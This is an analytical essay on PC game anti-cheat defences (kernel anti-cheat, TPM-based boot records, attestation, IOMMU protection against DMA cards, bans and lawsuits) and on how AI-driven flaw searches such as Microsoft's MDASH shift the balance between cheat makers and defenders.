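Disabled players face a higher risk of being wrongly flagged as cheaters because their equipment can produce unusual inputs. Embark can recognise the official accessibility devices, but these are expensive, and many disabled players use cheaper ones that cheaters also buy. For these, Embark tries to infer from a player's behaviour whether they are using the device as an aid or to cheat. This is fairer than banning the device, but a player with an uncommon disability may not resemble anyone in the data.

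### Anti-cheat in the kernel

Kernel anti-cheat can stop ordinary programs from opening the game's memory, refuse to run alongside drivers with known flaws, and look for code in the kernel that no approved driver put there. In their Black Hat talk, Collins and colleagues showed that Riot's anti-cheat, Vanguard, also keeps important values, such as opponents' positions, in a view of memory that only approved parts of Valorant can use, so a cheat that reads the ordinary view doesn't find them.

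Some cheats remain possible. A cheat can hide from the anti-cheat software if it starts first. Searching all of memory slows the game, and the lists of bad drivers and known cheats don't include new ones.

Players have good reasons to dislike software with this much power. A program in the kernel can read nearly everything on the PC, so they have to trust the studio about what it collects. A mistake in the program can also endanger the whole machine, as one in the Tower of Fantasy driver did. Vanguard disables part of Windows' own protection against kernel tampering to set a trap for unapproved code. Collins and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a PC is safest when its owner is playing Fortnite or Valorant. That may be true of attacks by other software, but it doesn't address concerns about the anti-cheat itself.

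Anti-cheat software can also conflict with operating system updates. TechSpot's *Latest Windows 11 update is crashing Battlefield 6* (2026) reports that a Windows update in September crashed several games that use Javelin, the anti-cheat made by Battlefield's publisher, EA.

Vanguard used to start with Windows and run even when nobody was playing, which caused a backlash when Riot introduced it. Since 24 June 2026, players with suitable PCs have been able to choose an on-demand mode, in which Vanguard starts with the game. According to Tom's Hardware, this mode relies on a new Windows feature that records every driver loaded since the PC started.

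The record uses the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that most recent PCs have. Each time a driver loads, Windows calculates a fingerprint of the driver and combines it with the value already in the chip:

new value = H(old value, driver's fingerprint)

H is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. If a cheat's driver loads and then removes itself before the game starts, its fingerprint still affects every later value. Software can add to the record but can't erase an entry without restarting the PC. An anti-cheat that starts late can therefore check which drivers loaded before it, although the record doesn't show whether one of them has an undiscovered flaw.

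PC Gamer's *You can finally turn Riot's Vanguard anti-cheat off* reports that about 35% of Riot's players already met the conditions for on-demand mode. *Riot Games' Vanguard no longer starts on boot for supported PCs* (Noorali, 2026) reports that another 3% have hardware that is too old for it but can keep playing in always-on mode. The remaining 62% or so would have to update Windows or change their settings to use on-demand mode. This mode reduces how long Vanguard runs, but players still have to trust Vanguard while they play.

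### Which drivers Windows will load

Microsoft has tightened control over the kernel in several steps this year. Since April, current versions of Windows 11 have no longer automatically trusted drivers that other companies signed under a scheme that ended in 2021. This denies cheat makers many old drivers that Microsoft never tested, though some widely used ones still work because they are on an exception list.

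Windows first monitors each PC for drivers that would violate the rule, and starts blocking them only after 100 hours of use and three restarts without finding one. A PC that regularly uses an old driver stays in this trial phase. That spares people whose printers would stop working, but it also does little to stop an owner who wants to use such a driver. Owners can also turn the rule off. A game can rely on the rule only if it can verify that the rule is active.

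Microsoft also blocks signed drivers with known flaws, a direct defense against vulnerable-driver attacks. But ydinkin's $600 search for driver flaws suggests that cheat makers could find other vulnerable drivers faster than defenders can block them.

Memory integrity is a more general defence. It uses the hypervisor to allow only approved code to run in the kernel, so cheat makers who exploit a flawed driver can't simply load their own code there. However, the driver may still let them read or change data, which can be enough for a cheat.

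In October 2026, Windows updates began turning on memory integrity automatically on eligible PCs, according to Help Net Security's *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026*. Memory integrity can slow games, and in 2022 Microsoft suggested that players turn it off. The updates leave it off on PCs where someone has done so, so the gaming PCs that most need checking may be among the last to have it.

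### Proving that a PC is in an approved state

Secure Boot makes the PC verify each program that runs before Windows, which stops cheats from loading first and hiding. But if a cheat has already taken over Windows, it may be able to fake the result when a game checks whether Secure Boot is on. Attestation addresses this with hardware-backed proof that the machine started in an approved state. The security chip signs a record of what ran during startup, and the studio's server checks the signature, so a cheat can't create a false record just by changing a reply on the PC.

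On 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced a standard version of this check. Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) lists eight requirements:

- a security chip
- Secure Boot
- isolation by the hypervisor
- memory integrity
- only signed drivers
- only Windows-certified drivers
- protection against kernel debuggers
- blocking of drivers with known flaws

A PC passes only if it meets all eight. Switching any of them off requires a restart, so a game can check once and rely on the result until the PC restarts. The feature is in preview, and Microsoft plans a general release in 2027.

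Killian (2026), in *Windows 11's New Security Check Could Let Game Makers Block Your PC*, reports that Microsoft wants developers to use the Windows 11 security check in place of their own separate checks. This should help small studios most, since they can't afford to build such checks themselves. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) reports that Blizzard's Battle.net is among the first services to test the check, but no company in the test has announced that it will lock out PCs that fail. Microsoft also plans to raise the standard over time, so a PC that passes today could fail later even if its owner changes nothing.

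The eight requirements don't include protection against DMA devices, so a studio that cares about expensive cheats will need more than the Windows check.

Some games already set their own security requirements. Battlefield 6 requires Secure Boot, and Kicevski (2026) reports in *Battlefield 6 Will Tighten Anti-Cheat Rules for Season 4* that EA scheduled strict enforcement of a TPM 2.0 requirement from 28 August. ROB RUN requires both only on its premium servers, according to Patskan (2026) in *ROB RUN TPM 2.0 & Secure Boot Guide*. That seems a sensible compromise, because people with older PCs can still play and those who care most about fair matches can choose the stricter servers.

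These requirements also shut out honest players. Anyone who turned Secure Boot off to install Linux beside Windows must turn it back on to play Battlefield 6. Homola (2026), in *Anti-cheat je nejlepší zeď, jakou kdy někdo kolem Windows postavil*, explains that kernel anti-cheats keep Battlefield, Valorant and Call of Duty from running on Valve's Steam Machine, a living-room PC with Linux. He argues that game studios are keeping players on Windows, which suits Microsoft very well.

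Epic Games, which makes Fortnite and Easy Anti-Cheat, announced a Linux anti-cheat in *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026). It uses security features already in Linux and adds no kernel module of its own. Epic plans to test it in Fortnite first. Players will need a kernel signed by an organisation on Epic's list, because anyone who builds their own kernel could make it give the anti-cheat false information. This would still exclude Linux users who build their own kernels, who may be the people who most value control of their PC.

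| Game | What the PC needs |
|---|---|
| Battlefield 6 | Secure Boot and TPM 2.0 |
| Valorant and League of Legends, to run Vanguard on demand | Windows 11 25H2, Secure Boot, TPM 2.0, memory integrity and DMA protection |
| ROB RUN, premium servers only | Secure Boot and TPM 2.0 |
| Fortnite on Linux (planned) | Approved signed kernel, Secure Boot, TPM 2.0, a record of the startup and, except on handhelds, DMA protection |

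Epic says the ideal system would stop anyone from tampering with a game and keep the player's data away from the anti-cheat and the studio. Such a system would address the privacy objection better than on-demand mode, which only limits when the anti-cheat runs, but earlier attempts to build one haven't caught on.

### The motherboards that misreported their protection

Anti-cheats first tried to stop DMA cards by recognising them, which led to the same contest over detection as with software cheats. Anti-cheats scan a PC's devices for the identifiers of known cheating cards, so cheat makers disguise the cards as ordinary devices such as network cards. Anti-cheats then check whether a supposed network card behaves like one.

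The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), part of most modern PCs, can protect a game's memory from a disguised card without having to detect the card. It controls which areas of memory each device may use, so the card cannot reach the game's memory unless the system has given it access.

The IOMMU has to start working before a cheating card can write to memory. On the motherboards with the flaw that Riot found in 2025, it didn't start in time, although the firmware reported that it had. Even if the owner had enabled every setting correctly, a card could put code into memory during the first seconds of startup, and that code could then hide from Vanguard.

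ASUS, Gigabyte, MSI and ASRock all issued security notices and firmware updates. According to Sarvepalli's vulnerability record, ASUS and ASRock were notified on 14 August 2025, and Riot published its account in December. So the manufacturers had about four months to prepare fixes before cheat makers could read about the problem.

A firmware update doesn't help until the owner installs it, and many never do. Riot Games therefore stops some Valorant players from starting the game until they update. It chooses them based on suspicious hardware behaviour or unusual statistics, but says a restriction doesn't necessarily mean it suspects the player of cheating, since the PC's setup may just resemble those of known cheaters. Riot was also considering extending the requirement to everyone in Valorant's top ranks, where cheating does the most damage and players have more reason to put up with the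 inconvenience.

The case also shows that attestation doesn't prove the firmware did what it reported. A security chip's signature proves only that nobody changed the record afterwards. Even a perfect IOMMU wouldn't stop image-recognition cheats, because they don't read the game's memory.

### Does stronger protection make cheats more expensive?

The best evidence comes from the Birmingham study of 11 shooters. Collins and colleagues ran 14 tests that imitated parts of a cheat, such as changing game files, attaching a debugger or putting code into the game. They ranked the anti-cheat systems by what they stopped and how severely they responded, then compared the ranking with cheat prices on 21 websites and with uptime, the share of a 37-day period for which sellers listed a cheat as working.

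| Game, strongest anti-cheat first | Average uptime of cheats | Cheats monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 50.0% | 17 |
| Fortnite | 69.8% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | 87.7% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | 83.3% | 16 |
| The Finals | 83.4% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | 73.8% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | 77.2% | 25 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 72.4% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 (tied) | 86.2% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 (tied) | 100.0% | 1 |
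| Battlefield 1 | 98.0% | 3 |

Cheats cost more for games with stronger anti-cheat. The correlation between price and strength was 0.948, where 1 would be a perfect match, while a game's popularity had almost no relation to the price. Cheats for better-protected games also worked less of the time, with a correlation of −0.765 between strength and uptime. This second link is much less certain because, with only 11 games, the usual margin of error runs from about −0.31 to −0.94, compared with 0.81 to 0.99 for price. Warzone's cheats, for example, worked less often than Battlefield 2042's, although Warzone's anti-cheat ranked five places lower.

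Average uptime also understates how much of the time a determined cheater could cheat. For every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat worked for the whole period. Valorant cheats averaged 50% uptime, but a cheater who picked the right seller would have had no interruptions, though he may have paid more.

Putting an anti-cheat in the kernel didn't guarantee a good result. Overwatch 2 ranked sixth without any kernel component, partly because Blizzard banned players for lighter offences and required a new phone number for each account. Warzone's anti-cheat ran in the kernel but detected none of the kernel-level tests. The study left out server-side behaviour analysis, so it may understate the defences of games such as Counter-Strike 2.

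Collins and colleagues suggest that strong protection makes cheats take more work to develop, which raises their prices. If labour is the main reason for this premium, AI should reduce it. If the premium comes mostly from a shortage of usable flaws or the need for special hardware, it should last longer. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison since coding agents became good. The 2025 Black Hat talk used the same uptime figures, which date from 2023 and 2024.

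Newer evidence is mostly anecdotal. GamesRadar+'s *As Battlefield 6 cheats already infest the open beta* reports that cheaters appeared after the beta's first day, even though the game required Secure Boot. This shows that hardening doesn't prevent all cheating, but not whether it made those cheats more expensive or made them fail sooner.

### Bans, identities and lawsuits

Detection achieves little if a banned player can come back in five minutes. The problem is worst in free games, where a new account costs nothing, and Riot Games says this business model doesn't work if bans don't last. Studios therefore ban the cheater's PC as well as the account.

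Suppose a studio bans a cheater every two months on average. If a new account and a tool to disguise his PC cost $30, the bans add $15 a month to the price of cheating. If the disguise fails and he has to replace $300 worth of parts each time, they add $150 a month. Collins and colleagues point out that hardware bans also burden cheat developers, because each failed test may get one of their PCs banned. That limits the trial and error that coding agents depend on.

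However, a hardware ban could affect someone who later buys the banned part used. Litchfield (2026), in *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU*, reports that a player said a used processor came with somebody else's ban. The head of Riot's anti-cheat disputed parts of the story. Studios could reduce this risk by requiring several parts to match before enforcing a ban, and by letting buyers appeal with a receipt.

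A ban on a verified person is harder to escape, because a cheater can't buy a new identity as easily as a new account. Play Safe ID's system takes this approach furthest by banning a cheater from every participating game. The cheater would need to borrow or steal somebody else's identity after each ban, and AI-written code wouldn't help with that.

Identity checks and shared bans also burden honest players. Players have to prove who they are to play a game, a leak could expose their documents or link their accounts, and many players are children. A wrongful ban does more harm when games share bans. If ten games shared bans and each wrongly banned one honest player in 1,000 every year, somebody who played all ten would have about a 1% chance each year of losing all of them. Identity checks are easier to justify for tournaments and ranked matches than for casual play, and shared bans need independent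 appeals.

Studios also sue cheat sellers. Blizzard won $8 million from the cheat maker Bossland in a US case that Bossland didn't contest, and the company shut down. Bungie won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats and successfully sued two other sites, Veteran Cheats and ring-1. Bungie's lawsuits seem to have persuaded most of these sellers to drop cheats for its game Destiny 2. When Collins and colleagues checked, only ring-1 still sold one, but all the sites that Bungie had sued were still in business.

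Cheat sellers are vulnerable to lawsuits because they need to take payments, which leave records. In the Veteran Cheats case, records from the payment company Stripe showed that the site had sold 5,848 Destiny 2 cheats in 19 months. A person who makes a cheat with AI for personal use leaves no such records and gives the studio little reason to sue. Lawsuits would be less useful if private cheats became common, though they would still restrain the businesses that supply most cheaters now.

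### Which defences survive cheap code?

*A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* compares defences by detection rate, effect on game performance, privacy and scalability. AI makes it important to ask also whether a defence would still work if cheats took almost no effort to write. The ranking below is a judgement based only on that last question.

| Rank | Defence | What a cheat maker would still need |
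|---|---|---|
| 1 | Withholding hidden information | Information that the game can't avoid sending |
| 2 | Checking actions on the server | A flaw in the server's rules, or an action they allow |
| 3 | Memory integrity and DMA protection, proved by attestation | An unrepaired flaw, or a cheat that needs only the picture |
| 4 | Behaviour analysis | Play that looks honest |
| 5 | Hardware and identity bans | New parts or a new identity after each detection |
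| 6 | Lawsuits and takedowns | A safe place to operate and a way to take payment |
| 7 | Blocking known flawed drivers | One flawed driver that isn't on the list |
| 8 | Code scrambling and lists of known cheats | More time on an AI model |

The top two options don't depend on the cheater's PC, so they work equally well against an expert, a beginner and an AI agent. How much they help varies with the type of game. A strategy game that hides much of the map can benefit greatly from withholding information, while a shooter on an open field gains little.

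Hardened PCs come third because a cheat maker needs a flaw to exploit as well as code. AI makes flaws easier to find, so this defence will weaken somewhat if manufacturers are slow to fix them. But one fix can block every cheat that relies on the same flaw, however many people have written their own versions. Attestation belongs with these protections because without it a PC's owner can switch them off and the studio may never know.

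Behaviour analysis ranks fourth because a cheat that only reveals information may hardly change how a person plays, and because studios have to tolerate some cheating to avoid banning innocent people. It could reasonably rank higher for shooters with good data, since it catches private cheats that aren't on any list of known cheats. Bans rank lower because they only work after something else has detected the cheater. They still matter a great deal, since they penalise cheaters each time they are caught, even if the code was free.

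Lists of known cheats are the weakest defence, because an AI agent could in principle write a new version for every customer. Giving each player a different copy of the game is stronger than ordinary code scrambling. In SRE-Bench, analysing a small program with the best public model cost an average of $13.50. If a studio changed every player's copy daily and each change required a new analysis at that price, maintaining a cheat would cost about $405 a month per customer, roughly 12 times a typical subscription. If an analysis cost only about a dollar, the monthly cost would be close to the subscription price, and the defence would no longer be worthwhile.

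## Can defenders use the same models to fix flaws first?

Memory integrity, attestation and a console's hypervisor can all fail if an attacker finds a flaw that the maker hasn't repaired. AI models can help the maker find that flaw first. In 2026 Microsoft, an independent game programmer and the British government all ran such searches and found many flaws quickly and cheaply. But a search protects people only if somebody repairs the flaws and the repairs reach their machines, and it does little against cheats that don't exploit a flaw.

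### More than 100 agents looking for mistakes

On 12 May 2026 Microsoft announced MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness. It runs more than 100 specialised agents on a mixture of large and small models. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes five stages:

1. The system indexes the source code and works out where an attacker could feed data into it.
2. Specialised agents read the risky parts and report possible flaws, with their evidence.
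3. Other agents argue for and against each report.
4. The system merges reports that describe the same flaw.
5. Where possible, agents build an input that triggers the flaw and run it as proof.

Taesoo Kim, who leads the work, explains MDASH's design in Microsoft's *From research to reality*. Each specialised agent looks for one kind of mistake, because an agent that has to look for every kind gets distracted. MDASH also runs a general-purpose agent, which finds more than half of the flaws, though mostly shallow ones. In the arguing stage, one agent plays a defensive software developer, who tends to reply that the program works as intended, and another plays an exploit writer. If they disagree, MDASH marks the report as less certain and checks it more thoroughly.

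MDASH found one flaw that involved six source files, none of which looked wrong alone. A Windows service copied a record without copying the memory the record pointed to, so two parts of the program later released the same memory. The best clue was another place in the code where Microsoft's programmers had handled the same situation correctly.

Microsoft first tested MDASH on a private driver that it uses to interview security researchers. The driver contains 21 planted flaws, and MDASH found them all with no false positives. The models could not have seen the driver in training. However, this was one run on one small program, and flaws meant for a job interview have to be findable in a reasonable time.

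The company also ran MDASH on old versions of real Windows components. In the one that manages a common type of log file, it found 27 of the 28 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years. That is 96%, but with so small a sample, the usual margin of error runs from about 82% to 99%. In the main networking component, it found all seven confirmed flaws.

These scores may also overstate the system's ability. Microsoft designed the specialised agents by studying past flaws and their fixes, which may have included some of those in the test. It also wrote an extension specifically for the log component. The 96% doesn't account for false alarms, so a scanner that flagged every line of code would score 100%. Microsoft warns that the result doesn't predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

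The 16 new Windows flaws are better evidence because nobody had told the system they existed. Ten were in kernel code, and an attacker could reach most of the 16 over a network without a password. Microsoft rated four as critical.

### From 200 fixes a month to more than 1,000

A month later, Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* (2026) reported ten more Windows flaws. Three were in Hyper-V, the Microsoft hypervisor that memory integrity depends on.

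The same post reports that MDASH's score on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws, had risen from 88% to 96.5%, counting any crash as a success. It missed 52 cases, 34 of them because it couldn't build a working trigger. Such failures hinder attackers more than defenders, because an attacker must trigger a flaw to use it, while a software maker can repair it without triggering it. Developers may, however, give unproved reports low priority.

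By November, Microsoft's researchers had used MDASH on the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes 59 reports to Linux developers, who had merged 38 fixes. The researchers also built eight exploits that gave an ordinary account full control of the machine, so some of these flaws were serious.

Microsoft's monthly security updates have grown sharply. June's update set a record with just over 200 fixes (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft breaks Patch Tuesday record with fixes for over 200 security flaws*). October's had 1,413. November's had 1,094, 726 of them in Windows (Otto, 2026, *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*). In July, Microsoft told customers to expect larger updates as AI found more flaws (*Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery*, 2026). The growth fits that prediction,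 though the totals include flaws that people found without AI.

Nobody knows how many flaws remain. A thousand fixes a month would make Windows much safer if it had 5,000 serious flaws, but not if it had 500,000.

### Ten-year-old flaws in game networking code

Glenn Fiedler based his warning to game programmers on an audit of his own code. His open-source networking libraries are more than ten years old and handle the data passing between players and servers in hundreds of released games. He was a fierce critic of generative AI. According to Takahashi, a fellow developer suggested one night in July 2026 that he try Claude Fable 5 on his code. Fiedler worked from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m.

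Fiedler had thought the libraries were completely secure. Given a fairly simple request, the model found significant bugs in four of them. It identified that the code was reading untrusted data from the network and traced how bad data could cause a crash. Fiedler spent two weeks and about $5,000 in model fees fixing everything, and estimates that the work would have taken ten times as long without AI.

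Fiedler said an attacker could have used flaws like these to crash a game's server or another player's game at will. For a cheater who is about to lose a match, that could be as useful as an aimbot. He also said an attacker could take over a console this way. That seems less likely with only one flaw, because consoles separate games from the rest of the system, but a flaw in a game could be the first step in such an attack.

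He first advised studios to install the new versions of his libraries immediately. He also told them to have the model audit all of a game's code, including its server code, at the highest effort setting, and said he wouldn't ship a game without doing this. The advice is good for any studio that can afford it. A $5,000 bill is small for a large publisher, but a commercial game has far more code than four networking libraries and would cost more to audit.

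The audit alone didn't protect the released games, because each studio still has to put the new library into its game and send players an update. Some of those hundreds of games probably no longer have anyone working on them. Fiedler also published a list of the bugs he fixed. Studios need it to judge the risk, but attackers can use it to find the same bugs in games that never update. Since the code was public all along, an attacker could have run the same search first.

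### The British government's pilot

The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a pilot in which nine government organisations spent a month using AI models to search their own published code for flaws. Teams met in person every week, with specialists from AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, and built their own tools around the models. One team used a chain of six agents, each of which challenged the previous one's output. Another ran ordinary scanners first and had models investigate the results.

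The pilot produced 407 findings and cost £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 per finding. Like the $600 figure for the driver flaw search, this excludes people's time. If five people from each organisation had spent four days on the pilot, at £400 a day each, their time would have added £72,000 and raised the cost to about £209 per finding.

The organisations already knew about some of the findings and had other protections in place. Other findings were new and serious. One flaw let an outsider run code on a government project's build system by posting a specially written comment. The organisations fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had used any of the 407.

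Checking was the hard part because the agents reported possible flaws much faster than people could confirm them. The organisers also concluded that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", since every repair still had to go through the usual review. The organisers found that many models near the frontier performed about equally well when the tools around them were good. That helps small studios that can't get access to the most restricted models, but it also helps attackers who use open-weight ones.

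### Has anyone checked an anti-cheat this way?

No anti-cheat company or console maker appears to have published an audit like these. Tencent reportedly uses language models to simulate attacks, but it has given no results. In November, Microsoft fixed a severe flaw in an Xbox Live networking service for Windows. It isn't clear whether AI found the flaw, and Childs (2026), in *The November 2026 Security Update Review*, thinks a real attack through it is unlikely.

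The closest published case comes from Netskope, a company that sells security software for office computers. *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs* (2026) describes how researchers gave an OpenAI cybersecurity model the source code of Netskope's own products and let it build and run the programs and read the debugger's output. The model found memory errors, including a confirmed one that crashed the Windows kernel.

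Anti-cheat companies could easily copy this approach. Their products also have a kernel component that takes requests from ordinary programs, and a mistake in that component made the Tower of Fantasy driver useful to ransomware gangs. A cheap search for such mistakes before release would protect players from flaws in the anti-cheat and address at least one of their complaints about it.

### Who gains more?

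A software maker has several advantages over an attacker with the same model. It has the source code and the notes that explain it, which matters because the agent that Kim, Lee and colleagues tested found fewer flaws even when only the function names were missing. The maker can search before release, when nobody else has the program, and may get early access to restricted models. Unlike an attacker, it also doesn't have to turn the flaws it finds into working exploits.

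But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed. Suppose an attacker finds five usable flaws and the maker independently finds and repairs 80% of all such flaws. The chance that at least one of the attacker's five survives is 67%. If the maker repairs 96%, the chance is still 18%. (The real chance would be lower if both sides use similar models and tend to find the same flaws.)

Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Linux developers say they are "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. If a team receives 100 valid reports a month and can fix 60, it will have 240 waiting after six months, and a new report at the back of the queue will wait four months. Fixing the worst flaws first reduces the harm, but someone has to identify them.

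AI can also help with repairs, though less reliably. Endor Labs, which sells security tools, tested whether agents could fix flaws in real code without breaking anything. Claude Code with Fable 5 produced working code in 59.8% of the tasks but a secure fix in only 19.0%. The company benefits from doubts about AI's fixes, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Even so, Microsoft has people review the fixes that AI proposes for Windows, which seems wise because a faulty update could crash millions of PCs.

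Then owners have to install the fix. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the business computers in one sample had installed an update two weeks after its release. Gaming PCs probably do better, because home versions of Windows usually update themselves. Linux distributors are also trying to shorten the wait. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has moved to a two-week update cycle because AI finds so many bugs.

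Attackers seem to be adapting to this delay. Of the 1,094 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, only one was already under attack. Childs attributes this to attackers getting more from using AI to study published fixes than from searching closed software for new flaws, rather than to a decline in attacks. His explanation is plausible, since agents were already good at working backwards from Linux fixes in early 2026. However, some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

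Who gains more therefore depends on whether a repair can reach the machine. The last column below is a judgement.

| Where the flaw is | Can the maker repair it? | Who probably gains more from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Windows, or a game that still gets updates | Yes | The maker, if owners update quickly |
| A console that plays online | Yes, and the maker can require the update | The maker |
| A driver that its maker still supports | Yes, but somebody must also block the old version | Unclear |
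| An abandoned driver | No, somebody can only block it | The attacker, until it's blocked |
| A console kept offline | Not after its owner stops updating | The person breaking into it |
| Boot code fixed in silicon | Only in newly made chips | The attacker |

By finding and fixing more flaws, console makers could also help people who want to run Linux or pirated games on a console they keep offline with old firmware, because each fix in new firmware is a clue to a flaw that still exists in the old version. This does not harm online games.

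A console maker can fix boot code in silicon only before it manufactures the chip. It can search the code with the best models available at that time, but attackers can try again with every new model for as long as people own the console. A search for coding mistakes also misses some physical attacks, such as Gaasedelen's on the Xbox One. Taesoo Kim says agents still struggle with side channels, partly because these depend on how a program performs when it runs.

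### Cheats that don't need a flaw

Even if a tool like MDASH found every flaw in Windows, many cheats would still work because they use features that work as intended, which are not flaws for it to report. These include the functions Microsoft provides to let one program read another's memory, an administrator's power over their own PC, and the features that DMA cards and image-recognition cheats use.

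As an invented example, suppose a game has 100 cheats on sale. Sixty read memory through ordinary Windows functions, ten use a DMA card or the picture on the screen, and thirty rely on a flawed driver. If defenders found and blocked 80% of the flawed drivers, they would stop at most 24 of the 100 cheats. In practice they would stop fewer, because some sellers would switch to an unblocked driver.

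The driver cheats may matter most, since they can get past a kernel-level anti-cheat. So removing flaws is still worthwhile for a studio with strong protection, but it achieves very little for one whose anti-cheat lets any program read the game's memory.

Studios could get more out of the same models by having them examine a game's design as well as its code. Bryant and Saiedian (2021), in *An evaluation of videogame network architecture performance and security*, note that players can exploit the design of a game's networking to gain an unfair advantage. An agent with the source code could list everything the server sends to a player before he needs it, and everything it accepts from his PC without checking. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, but it would help studios withhold data until players need it and check what their PCs send, the two defences that work best when cheats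 are easy to write.

### How long can a flaw stay secret?

A secret flaw is useful to an attacker only until somebody else finds and reports it, which used to take a long time. Jenny Guanni Qu, a researcher at Pebblebed, studied 125,183 Linux kernel bugs from 20 years and found that the average bug went unnoticed for 2.1 years, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average*. Her figure covers all kinds of bugs, many unrelated to security.

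AI appears to be shortening that time. Penligent, a security company, describes how two researchers independently reported the same flaw in software for encrypting network traffic, nine hours apart. The PlayStation 5 hypervisor flaw had a similar history. These are striking cases that people chose to write about, so they don't show how common rediscovery is.

If a flaw has a 4% chance each month of being found and reported, it lasts about two years on average and has a 78% chance of surviving for six months. At 20% a month, those figures fall to five months and 26%.

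That change would hurt cheat sellers more than ransomware gangs. A gang that needs a flaw for one week would still have a 95% chance of keeping it that long. A seller with monthly subscribers needs his cheat to work all year, so he would have to find a new flaw about every five months instead of every two years. AI could also help him find replacements, but he would have to rebuild and test the cheat each time.

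Rediscovery helps players only if the second person reports the flaw. If a rival cheat seller finds it, the flaw stays open and more cheaters use it, although a studio is then more likely to notice. Bounties encourage reporting and reward hunters who search quickly. People who want to keep a flaw for harmless purposes lose out, as Nguyen did with his Linux project.

Flaws in obscure drivers will probably stay secret longest. Taesoo Kim says that extending MDASH to programs without source code, including many Windows drivers, is future work. But ydinkin's search cost about $3 per driver, so a first pass over all 1,654 drivers in that collection would cost about $5,000, which Microsoft or a large anti-cheat company could easily afford. Confirming the results would cost much more, but an anti-cheat company could start by blocking the riskiest drivers that hardly any of its players use.
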